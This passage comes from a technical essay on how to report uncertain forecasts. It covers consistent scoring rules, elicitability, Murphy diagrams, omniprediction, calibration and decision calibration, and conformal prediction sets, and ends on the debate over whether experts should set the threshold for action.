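The owner can avoid the large loss by running the old system alongside the new one for a month, at a cost of 10. If bankruptcy would cost the owner 500, the cost-loss ratio is 10/500, or 2%. This is well below the 8% chance of the loss, so the owner should pay for the extra month. If the advisor reported only the mean, the owner would think the firm could easily afford the move.

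Both losses have a mean of 19.2, so the mean can't be used to tell them apart. The insurer would charge the same premium for either, but both managers would change their reserves, and the owner would have no reason to keep the old system running if the loss were certain to be 19.2. The other reports also fail to reflect some differences. If the worst outcome were 2,000 instead of 200, the median, the 90% quantile and the chance of exceeding 100 would all stay the same, while the mean would rise to 163.2.

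### What a request for a forecast has to specify

If the firm asks only "how much will it cost?", 0, 10 and 19.2 are all defensible answers. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) argues that anyone who requests a single number must either tell the forecaster in advance how the answer will be scored or name the statistic wanted, such as the mean or the 90% quantile. In the second case, whoever scores the forecasts must use a consistent score, one whose expected value is lowest for a forecaster who reports that statistic.

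To show what goes wrong otherwise, Gneiting simulates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knows how the values arise and forecasts the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The last row of the table is for a forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge and also knows in advance how the forecasts will be scored. Lower scores are better.

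| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Told the score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician loses to the pessimist on two of the four scores and to the optimist on another. Most daily values are small and a few are very large, so the median is less than half the mean. A forecaster scored on absolute error should report the median. Dividing the error by the outcome favors low forecasts even more. A forecast near zero is never wrong by more than 100% of the outcome, while a moderate forecast can be wrong by a factor of thousands on a day when the value is tiny. The best strategy under this score is therefore to forecast near zero. Yet businesses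 commonly use this score, the absolute percentage error. In three of the four surveys Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for a daily maximum temperature but had no policy on which statistic to give or which loss to minimise, according to *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022). A team at the bureau tried to work out a loss from what the public seemed to mind. Five errors of 1°C seemed better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which rules out absolute error. An error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast seemed better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared error. The team settled on Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to 3°C and linearly beyond that. The best report under this loss lies between the median and the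 mean. For the firm's records, with the threshold at 3, it would be 2, which none of the four users above could use.

Outsiders can recover only part of a missing instruction from a forecaster's record. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, compared forecasts with outcomes to estimate which statistic the forecaster had in effect been reporting. They applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and to European forecasts of rain in London. Both sets of forecasts behaved like quantiles, or a related statistic, whose level changed with the circumstances, and both tended to exaggerate when an extreme was expected. The method cannot recover the forecaster's loss function, because many losses lead to the same report. For example, the mean is the best report under squared error and a whole family of other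 losses.

A number from a language model is ambiguous in the same way. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) treats three quantities as separate targets when a model predicts the next value in a series: the number the model gives when it always picks the most likely continuation, the mean of many sampled answers, and their median. A user who receives the first number has no reason to assume it equals the mean or the median.

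Even when told the costs, a model may report the wrong quantile. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave the stocking problem to three language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. When demand was uniform or bell-shaped, all three ordered too little of high-margin goods and too much of low-margin ones, pulling their orders toward average demand as people do. This bias was weaker when demand was lopsided, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o then ordered slightly too much of the high-margin goods. A shop that knows its costs can avoid the bias by asking for the predictive distribution and finding the quantile itself, provided the distribution is sound.

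### Statistics that need a companion

Some statistics cannot be scored on their own. A statistic is elicitable if there is a score whose expected value, for every predictive distribution, is lowest only at the statistic's true value. A forecaster paid by such a score does best by reporting honestly, and a user can compare two forecasters by their average scores. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and a quantile through the lopsided linear cost of the stocking problem.

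Gneiting credits Osband with a test that many statistics fail. If two distributions have the same value t of an elicitable statistic, an equal mixture of them must also have the value t. This is because reporting t gives the lowest expected score under each distribution. If a coin toss decides which distribution the outcome comes from, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so reporting t still gives the lowest.

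Variance fails this test. An outcome certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one certain to be 10, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 25. So no score can reward honest reports of variance alone.

Expected shortfall, a risk measure used in finance, fails too. It is the average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst tenth. For the firm's records, the worst tenth consists of the 8% chance of losing 200 and 2 percentage points of the chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 162. A certain loss of 162 has the same expected shortfall. But if a coin toss decides between the two, the worst tenth consists of a 4% chance of losing 200 and a 6% chance of losing 162, and the expected shortfall rises to 177.2.

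Both statistics measure the cost that remains after the best possible decision. Variance is the lowest expected squared error that any estimate can achieve. *Isotonic regression for functionals of elicitation complexity greater than one* (2021) describes expected shortfall in the same way, as the lowest expected loss in the problem whose solution is a quantile. For the worst tenth of losses, the formula is

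expected shortfall = the minimum over x of [x + E(excess of Y over x)/0.1].

For the firm, the bracket equals 192 at x = 0, 162 at x = 10, 170 at x = 50 and 200 at x = 200. The minimum is at x = 10, the 90% quantile. A forecaster who reports the shortfall without x leaves out the decision that results in that cost.

Variance and expected shortfall can each be scored if the forecaster also reports a second number. Mean and variance can be scored as a pair because they contain the same information as the mean of Y and the mean of Y², which are both ordinary averages. Expected shortfall is harder because no such conversion is available. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) proposes forecasting it in two steps, first the quantile and then the average beyond it. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that, under mild conditions,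 a single score can reward honest reports of the quantile and the expected shortfall together. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, ask how many numbers a forecaster must report before a given statistic can be worked out from them.

Variance and expected shortfall are still useful to someone who can calculate them from the full distribution. But when an advisor reports only "the variance is 25" or "the worst tenth averages 162", users have no score for rewarding accuracy in that one number. They should therefore ask for the mean alongside the variance, or the quantile alongside the expected shortfall. Fissler and Ziegel note that the most likely value of a continuous quantity is not elicitable either, which is another reason to be careful with a model's most likely answer.

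### Scores as collections of yes/no decisions

Many scores are consistent for the same elicitable statistic, so choosing the statistic doesn't determine which score to use. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that, apart from some irregular cases, every consistent score for a mean or a quantile is a weighted sum of very simple scores. Each simple score is the regret from one yes/no decision with a threshold θ.

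The stocking problem shows how this works for a quantile. Each unit of stock can be treated as a separate decision about whether to order the θ-th unit. A shop that orders x units says yes to every unit up to x and no to the rest. If demand y is higher than x, the shop was wrong to refuse the units between x and y, and each one cost it u, for a total of u(y − x). If demand is lower, it was wrong to order the units between y and x, and each one cost it o, for a total of o(x − y). Adding up the costs of the separate decisions therefore gives exactly the lopsided linear cost.

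For the mean, the decision is an investment. An investor can pay θ now for an uncertain return y, and does so if the reported mean x is above θ. The decision turns out wrong when θ lies between x and y, and the regret is then the distance between y and θ. If prices are evenly spread and y is above x, the total regret is

∫ₓʸ (y − θ) dθ = (y − x)²/2.

Squared error is therefore twice the total regret of a group of investors, one for each possible price. The earlier result about the Brier score is the special case in which the outcome is 0 or 1 and θ is the cost-loss ratio.

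Taxes change which statistic an investor needs. Suppose a stake in a start-up will return 0, 10 or 200 with the same probabilities as before. An untaxed investor should pay up to the mean of 19.2. If the state takes half of any profit and allows no deduction for losses, the investor should pay at most about 11.7, the price at which the expected loss equals half the expected profit. Ehm and colleagues identify this value as an expectile, a lopsided version of the mean, and show that expectiles are the right thresholds for investors who pay different tax rates on profits and losses.

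The result also makes it possible to compare two forecasters without choosing a score. Ehm and colleagues plot average regret against θ and call the plot a Murphy diagram. A forecaster with lower regret at every θ is better under every consistent score for the statistic. Otherwise, as with value curves, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter.

General measures of how close two distributions are can hide this dependence. *LLM-SAA* (2026) had four language models generate demand distributions for 300 items and compared them with a random baseline. The baseline was better on one common measure of distance and worse on another. The paper also scored the stocking decisions based on these distributions. The models did no better than the baseline on average but much better in the worst case, and a shop could not have learned both results from either distance alone.

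### How many numbers serve every user

An advisor with many users may not know any of their losses in advance. Machine learning researchers call a predictor designed for this situation an omnipredictor. It is trained once, before the user's loss is known. When a user supplies a loss, a separate calculation turns the prediction into an action. For every loss in some family, the resulting actions are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best decision rule in a chosen class.

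For a yes/no event, the probability alone is enough, because it determines the expected loss of every action. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) studies how efficiently a learner can find such predictions. With K possible outcomes, K − 1 probabilities are enough because the last follows from the others. A forecaster restricted to linear scores of the input data sometimes needs fewer than K − 1 scores. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number needed in the worst case is the smaller of K − 1 and the number of input features.

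When the outcome can be any value in a range, the number of statistics needed depends on the losses. Gopalan and colleagues scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1 and ask how many statistics are needed to estimate the expected loss of every action to within ε. They define a statistic as the average of some function of the outcome, such as a probability or the mean of the squared outcome, which excludes quantiles.

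| Family of losses | Statistics needed | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss, yes/no outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Even powers (y − t)² up to (y − t)ᵖ | p | 4 if p = 4 |
| Convex losses without sudden jumps | about ε^(−2/3) | about 22, before other factors |
| All losses without sudden jumps | about 1/ε | about 100 |

A Lipschitz loss changes by no more than the outcome does. For these losses, the advisor can divide the range of outcomes into 1/ε equal bins and report the probability of each. The loss varies by at most ε within a bin, so the bin probabilities are enough to calculate the expected value of any such loss to within ε.

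Far fewer numbers would not be enough. At points spaced 4ε apart along the range, a permitted loss can be either 2ε or −2ε, in any pattern. If there are fewer statistics than points, probability can be moved between the points without changing any reported statistic. A loss that is high where probability was added and low where it was removed will then have a different expected value, although the report is the same.

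A convex loss cannot zigzag, because its slope never decreases as the outcome rises. Squared error, absolute error and the cost of holding the wrong stock are all convex. Any convex loss is a straight line plus a weighted sum of "hinges", each of which is zero up to some point and then rises steadily, as the cost of a shortage does once demand exceeds the stock. Because the slope can rise only from −1 to 1, the total weight is limited, so an advisor who conveys the average of each hinge accurately has given enough information for any decision with a convex loss.

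A fine grid has m = 1/ε hinges, so reporting all of them would save nothing. Gopalan and colleagues report only every k-th hinge, which takes m/k numbers. A missing hinge differs from a reported neighbour by at most k on/off steps, few enough that a rough approximation of each step is sufficient. A known technique for fitting many almost perpendicular directions into a small space provides all of these approximations from about k² numbers. The total, m/k + k², is smallest when k is about m^(1/3), which makes it about m^(2/3), or ε^(−2/3). Gopalan and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

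The saving appears only when ε is very small. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) gives the size as ln^(4/3)(1/ε) × ε^(−2/3) times an unstated constant. Even if the constant is 1, that is about 165 numbers at ε = 0.01, more than the 100 that plain bins require. The paper also shows that the count grows quickly when the outcome has several parts. A user who cares about temperature, wind and rain together may need a three-dimensional grid, with a million cells at the same accuracy.

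Even powers of y − t are easier to handle because they can be multiplied out. For p = 2, (y − t)² = y² − 2ty + t², so the averages of y and y² are enough to calculate the expected loss for every t. Likewise, the first p moments (the averages of y, y² and so on up to yᵖ) are enough for every even power up to p. If some error is acceptable, roughly √p moments are enough.

Two statistics are enough for every squared-error loss, while the absolute-error losses |y − t| require about as many as the whole convex family. Knowing the expected value of |y − t| for every t amounts to knowing the entire distribution. As shown earlier, a user with absolute error needs only the median to choose an action, but the median doesn't give the expected loss of that action, and it doesn't help a retailer whose wholesale price has just changed.

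### With room for three or four numbers

No set of three or four numbers can serve every user of a quantity that varies over a range. If a report divides the range into four equal bins and gives the probability of each, users can estimate their expected loss only to within a quarter of the range, even when the loss has no jumps. Many yes/no decisions have a jump. For example, an untreated road costs nothing at 33°F and $6,000 at 32°F. If a user's threshold falls inside a bin, the chance of crossing it is uncertain by up to the bin's whole probability.

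Giving the firm several kinds of summary does not solve this problem. Its possible losses of 0, 10 and 200, with probabilities 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, have the four summaries in the earlier table, which are a median of 0, a 90% quantile of 10, a mean of 19.2 and an 8% chance of exceeding 100. Losses of 0, 10 and 212.5, with probabilities 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, have the same four summaries. An owner who can survive a loss of up to 205 is safe under the first distribution but has an 8% chance of ruin under the second. If the possible losses are known to be 0, 10 and 200, the probabilities of the last two (32% and 8%) give every user the full distribution.

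The advisor should choose a summary based on what its users have in common. If there are only a few possible outcomes, it should report the probability of each. Road managers who share a limit of 32°F but have different costs need the exceedance probability for that limit. Growers with similar cost-loss ratios but different crops need the quantile at that ratio. If most users' ratios are small, as were the few Richardson collected, three or four quantiles near the dangerous end of the distribution will be more useful than the same number spread evenly. Users who pool many independent losses need the mean. A lender who also wants the expected shortfall should get the quantile with it.

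Reporting more numbers would serve more users, but the numbers are harder to verify. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the data needed to check whether several statistics are jointly calibrated grows exponentially with the number of statistics. An advisor that can answer follow-up questions can instead keep the full distribution and calculate the relevant summary once a user gives a limit or a pair of costs. The retailer could then ask for the 75% quantile one day and the 40% quantile the next, from the same forecast.

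## What calibrated probabilities and prediction sets guarantee

Most users get one fixed report and have to decide how far to trust it. A theorem from the 1950s establishes when one report is at least as good as another for an ideal user, who knows how often each outcome follows each possible report. Calibration and prediction sets offer weaker guarantees to users who have little more than the report itself.

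### Finer and coarser reports

The statistician David Blackwell proved the theorem in 1951 and extended it in 1953. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out as three equivalent conditions on a pair of reports:

- Someone could produce the second report from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the outcome. Statisticians call the second report a garbling of the first.
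- Every strategy that is possible with the second report is also possible with the first.
- Every user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule does at least as well on average with the first report, whatever the user's losses and prior beliefs.

The first condition implies the others because a user with the first report can garble it privately and then act as they would with the second. Conversely, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if the second report allows some strategy that the first does not, the second is strictly better in some decision problem.

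Replacing a probability with a category is a garbling, so it can only reduce the forecast's value to an ideal user. The valley forecaster gives a 1% chance of freezing on 600 nights, 10% on 240, 25% on 100 and 75% on 60. Suppose the forecaster instead announces "low" for 1%, "moderate" for 10% and 25%, and "high" for 75%. The roads freeze on 49 of the 340 moderate nights, or 14.4%. That is below the town manager's threshold of 16.7%, so the town leaves its roads unsalted on all of them. With the numbers, the manager would salt on the 100 nights at 25% and save $50,000. Only users with thresholds between 10% and 25% lose money this way. The hospital's manager salts on every moderate night with or without the numbers, and the warehouse's manager salts on none.

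Many pairs of reports can't be ranked this way. A warning issued when the probability is 10% or more and a warning issued when it is 75% are both garblings of the valley's probabilities, but neither is a garbling of the other. The hospital does better with the first warning, and the warehouse does better with the second.

Real users can also fall short of the ideal. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) cites a result by Whitmeyer that covers a class of non-Bayesian ways of updating beliefs. For each one, there is some decision in which a more informative report leaves the user worse off. Suppose the town manager has learned from experience not to salt the roads after "moderate", but doubles any small percentage. Given the numbers, this manager salts on the 240 nights at 10% as well as on the 100 at 25%. The total bill is $436,000, compared with $390,000 under the vaguer words.

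### Taking a probability at face value

An ideal user knows that "moderate" means 14.4%, but someone who reads "25%" for the first time can only take the number at face value. Calibration makes this safe for users who care about average results. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that if forecasts are calibrated, these users can do no better than to act as if each forecast were correct.

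This guarantee compares only rules that use nothing but the forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives a single 20% chance of freezing for all the town's roads. A quarter of them are bridges, which freeze on 35% of nights with this forecast, and the rest freeze on 15%. The average is 20%, so the forecast is calibrated, and the manager salts every road. Salting only the bridges would be cheaper. Multicalibration is a stronger property that requires forecasts to be calibrated both overall and within each of a list of groups, such as bridges.

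Calibrated forecasts can also contain very little information, as with the advisor that gives the base rate every night. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an example where this happens even though the forecasts vary. Adapted to roads, the example has one road that always freezes and one that never does, with equally many forecasts for each. For the road that never freezes, the forecaster randomly gives a 1/3 chance of freezing two-thirds of the time and a 2/3 chance otherwise. For the road that always freezes, the proportions are reversed. A third of the 1/3 forecasts are therefore for the road that always freezes, as are two-thirds of the 2/3 forecasts. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who checked which road it was would know the outcome for certain.

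### Decision calibration

Calibration is hard to check when there are many possible outcomes. If a forecaster rounds the probabilities of seven skin conditions to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible forecasts, and a tester needs enough cases of each. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, which give more than 10²³ possible forecasts.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking only what matters to the decisions at hand. A forecast is decision calibrated for a set of users if the costs they would expect from it match their actual costs on average. Let p be the forecast, δ a rule that turns forecasts into actions, Y the actual outcome and Ŷ an imaginary outcome drawn from p. The condition is

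**average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p))**

for every loss ℓ in the set and every rule δ that is optimal for one of those losses. Each user then has two guarantees. Acting on the forecast with their own loss is at least as good, on average, as following the rule of any other user in the set. They can also work out their average cost before any outcome is known, which helps a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients.

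Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of freezing on 100 nights, of which four freeze, and a 4% chance on another 100, of which two freeze. Neither number is calibrated. The hospital, town and warehouse managers all have thresholds above 4%, so they salt on none of these nights. They expect six freezes and get six, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for them. But an airport with a threshold of 2.5% would salt on the safer 100 nights, leave the others unsalted, and suffer four freezes on the unsalted nights where it expected two.

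Several familiar kinds of calibration are equivalent to decision calibration for particular sets of users. AI developers often check only whether a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either accept the top answer or decline to answer, and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad. That set excludes a doctor for whom missing a melanoma is worse than missing eczema.

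Zhao and colleagues' method achieves decision calibration for everyone who chooses among at most K actions. It searches for the decision rule under which the forecasts are furthest off, shifts the forecasts for each action by their average error, and repeats. The data required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, but the search is computationally demanding, so in practice they approximate it. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) proves that even checking decision calibration, for users who always take the exactly optimal action, needs more data when the outcome has more dimensions.

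Zhao and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. In one example, a hospital decides whether to treat. Its actual loss was generally much greater than the original forecasts implied, but after about five rounds of correction the expected and actual losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly. The benefits were smaller on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The method therefore mainly helped users predict the losses from their decisions, and researchers have since applied the same idea to weather models. Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration holds only on average, and a constant forecast can satisfy it. A hospital can rely on the guarantee for its patients as a group, but cannot offer it to an individual patient.

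### One predictor for many losses

Decision-calibrated forecasts can still be poor, so a user might do better with some other rule. The omnipredictors described earlier limit this shortfall. For each loss function they cover, acting on their predictions gives an average loss at most ε above that of the best rule in a comparison set. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of a person who may have COVID-19. The same probability could inform both whether that person should go for a stroll and whether they should work in a nursing home. Training a model for one of these decisions and adjusting its output for the other can fail. In a simple case with two inputs, the best linear rule weights the inputs differently when the loss function changes, and standard recalibration cannot recover what the first model left out.

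The rival rules have to be limited because competing with every possible rule would require learning the true probability in every case. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) cites a bound for that task under which halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data when there are ten inputs.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* uses a short argument from earlier work to explain why such predictors are possible. In an imaginary world where outcomes follow the predictor's own probabilities, acting on the predictions is optimal by definition. If every rival rule has the same expected loss in that world as in reality, to within ε, and acting on the predictions does too, then no rival can beat the predictor by more than 2ε in reality. The requirement on acting on the predictions is a form of decision calibration, and the requirement on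 the rivals ensures that the predictions also reflect the information the rivals use.

A method from 2023 needed data in proportion to 1/ε¹⁰, whereas learning to minimise a single loss takes about 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, that is ten billion cases against a hundred, ignoring constants. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* closed nearly all of this gap in 2025 for yes/no outcomes and a very broad family of losses. The 2025 method assumes access to a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule in a class, which can be hard to compute, and its predictor is randomised.

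Gibbs and Tibshirani partly explain why earlier omniprediction methods needed so much data. Most of them achieved omniprediction by making predictions that were both calibrated and unbiased across many reweightings of the data, which the two prove is harder than omniprediction itself. With n cases, the error for that harder goal can shrink no faster than n^(−2/5), while omniprediction can achieve about n^(−1/2). For 100,000 cases, those rates are 0.010 and 0.003, ignoring constants. They also found a deterministic method that works for every user who takes a yes/no probability at face value and acts on it optimally, as long as the stakes are bounded.

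Random answers are awkward in an advisor because two identical patients could receive different probabilities. Fixing the random choices in advance would prevent this, but it can break calibration. In the example of the two roads, the forecasts are no longer calibrated if the forecaster settles on 1/3 for one road and 2/3 for the other. In June 2026, Noarov and Roth solved the problem for general losses without needing appreciably more data. Their method first estimates a range for the true chance in each case, which is narrow for cases that often recur in the data and wide for rare ones. Predictions must stay close to this range, so fixing the random choices does little harm.

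These results are strongest for yes/no outcomes. With k possible outcomes, the method in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases, or a million at ε = 0.1 with five outcomes. Any method that goes through calibration, as theirs does, needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with k. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* extends the guarantee to risk-averse users and numerical outcomes, but the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities predicted.

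For an AI assistant, the favourable case is predicting the probability that an answer contains an error. Gibbs and Tibshirani suggest that users of a language model could use this probability to decide whether to trust the output or look for help. The hobbyist and the hospital administrator could then share one predictor, provided that future questions resemble the training data. But the guarantee is only relative to the rival rules, so if none of them can distinguish good answers from bad, an omnipredictor might not either.

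### How to build a prediction set

Conformal prediction can build prediction sets from any model, even one with badly calibrated probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version, which uses labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Suppose a clinic has 99 such cases, all photographs of skin conditions, and wants sets that contain the true condition 90% of the time.

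1. For each photograph, take the probability that the model gave to the true condition and subtract it from 1. A high score means the model was surprised.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, include every condition whose score is at most 0.85, which means every condition to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient 50% for eczema, 28% for psoriasis, 16% for melanoma and 6% for ringworm, the set contains the first three. If it gives 93% for eczema, the set contains only eczema.

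The method assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The new patient's true score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets. If the clinic starts to see a different kind of patient, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee does not hold.

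The 90% is an average over patients, and also over the batches of 99 photographs that the clinic might have drawn. With a single batch of that size, the long-run coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. Coverage can differ much more between groups of patients. Suppose nine in ten patients have ordinary rashes and the rest have unusual ones, and the sets contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time for ordinary rashes but 45% of the time for unusual ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the set for a patient with an unusual rash is more likely to omit the correct diagnosis than to include it.

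No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. With more data, a designer can guarantee it for chosen groups, such as each age band. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which ordinary conformal prediction does not provide.

### Sets for cautious users

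Calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result. Kiyani and colleagues ask what suits people who want to guard against bad outcomes. In each case, their user chooses an action and a floor, a utility level that the result should not fall below. The floors must hold in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases, and the user wants the highest possible average floor.

They prove that if the user knows only that the sets have the promised coverage, and α is below 0.5, the best rule against the least favourable data is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is best. They also prove that, with well-designed sets, this rule does as well as any policy based on the full predictive distribution. To build such sets, start with the best possible actions and floors, and in each case include every outcome for which the chosen action meets its floor. These sets have the required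 coverage by construction, and applying the worst-case rule to them guarantees floors at least as high.

The main test uses chest X-rays and four possible actions. The table shows each action's utility under two of the four conditions, and the results of different rules when those two conditions are the only candidates.

| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
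| Utility if normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Utility if COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case for the set {normal, COVID-19} | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| Expected utility if COVID-19 has a 20% chance | **8.0** | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Expected utility if COVID-19 has a 70% chance | 3.0 | 2.7 | **7.6** | 6.8 |

A user who follows the worst-case rule orders more tests whenever the set contains both conditions. In the experiment, users who maximised expected utility from calibrated probabilities took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The cautious method reduced this to below 10% at α = 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, it cut bad recommendations by 75% but lowered average utility by 15%.

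The X-ray result depends heavily on the utilities. If only these two conditions are possible, a hospital maximising expected utility would take no action until the chance of COVID-19 reached 43%. A hospital that found this unacceptable could assign a much lower utility to a missed infection, and it would then test more often using the same calibrated probabilities. Part of the cautious method's advantage may therefore come from a utility table that penalises missed infections too little.

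The designer must also know the user's utilities and α to build the best sets. That information also lets the designer work out which action to recommend. The set therefore adds little to a recommendation with a stated floor, except to show which conditions the floor covers. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one method could serve many cautious users with different utilities, as omnipredictors do for users who care about average utility.

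### Sets without weights

Hullman and colleagues accept the worst-case result and agree that such caution may be reasonable in medicine. But they object that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely, so users who want good average results have no clear rule to follow. In the table above, the same set appears with a 20% and a 70% chance of COVID-19, even though the best action on average at 20% is the opposite of the best action at 70%.

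A prediction set doesn't include probabilities for its members, and people might fill them in differently. Suppose diseases A, B and C have base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a doctor sees the set {B, C} with a stated coverage of 95%. One doctor might divide the 95% in proportion to the base rates, which gives C a 32% chance. Another might assume the disease is in the set and treat B and C as equally likely, which gives C a 50% chance. If a treatment for C is worthwhile above 40%, the second doctor prescribes it and the first does not, although they have the same information and goals. A third doctor might have records of how often each disease was the true one when this set appeared. That doctor could use the records to choose the best action for patients with this set, and would not need the 95% figure.

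Blackwell's theorem supports the objection. Anyone who has the model's probabilities and the threshold can work out the set, but nobody can recover the probabilities from the set, so an ideal user never gains by receiving the set instead of the probabilities. The case for sets therefore depends on users who are not ideal or on uncalibrated probabilities. A short list can save a doctor from considering a thousand conditions, and its length gives a rough idea of how hard the case is. Hullman and colleagues note that the differences measured so far between conformal sets and simpler lists are small, though trials of AI advice test more directly how people use them.

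### Experts with information of their own

Hospitals often keep a doctor in charge because the doctor may know something the model does not. When the doctor has no such knowledge, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to produce the best decisions, and the purpose of reporting uncertainty is to persuade the doctor to rely on the model. When the doctor does know more, even a calibrated probability can mislead them if they take it at face value.

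Suppose a model gives a calibrated 10% chance of melanoma from a photograph. The doctor asks whether the mole has changed recently, which the photograph cannot show. Among patients with similar photographs, one in five has a mole that has changed, and 40% of those have melanoma, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If urgent referral is worthwhile above a 5% chance of melanoma, a doctor who relies on the model alone refers all these patients, while one who also uses the patient's answer refers only the fifth whose moles have changed.

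The most useful report would be calibrated given both the model's prediction and the doctor's own judgment. Building it requires records of what doctors thought before they saw the model's answer, and methods for detecting whether experts know anything beyond the model's prediction are recent. Without such a report, the doctor has to combine the prediction with their own judgment. A recent change is about six times as common in melanoma as in the other cases here (80% against 13%), so Bayes' rule turns the model's odds of 1 to 9 into 6 to 9, which is the 40% chance. This calculation starts from the model's 10%, and a set that lists eczema and melanoma does not provide that number.

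## Arguments over who should set the threshold for action

The theory so far ranks reports by how useful they are to the people who use them. Saying that an advisor *owes* someone a report adds the claim that withholding it would wrong that person. An advisor can owe someone a report even if it wouldn't affect their decision. For example, few people think a surgeon may withhold the risks of an operation from a patient who would agree to it whatever the risks. AI systems have no legal duties of their own, so any such duty falls on whoever builds or deploys them.

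An advisor that answers "safe" has set the threshold for acceptable risk for the person who will bear the consequences. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether experts can avoid making that decision and whether they should.

### Three answers about a well

A laboratory has tested a shared well and estimates a 20% chance that the water is contaminated this week. The laboratory can tell users "safe", "unsafe" or "20%". The last three columns of the table show each user's expected cost after each answer, assuming that all users obey "safe" or "unsafe" but apply the cost-loss rule to "20%".

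| User | Cost of other water | Loss if the well is contaminated | Cost-loss ratio | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | "20%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family with a baby | $50 | $5,000 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Café | $600 | $2,400 | 0.25 | $480 | $600 | $480 |
| Farmer watering horses | $150 | $300 | 0.5 | $60 | $150 | $60 |

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists cannot accept or reject a hypothesis on the evidence alone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required, before the first atomic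 explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in those terms. He concludes that making value judgments is part of a scientist's job, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is.

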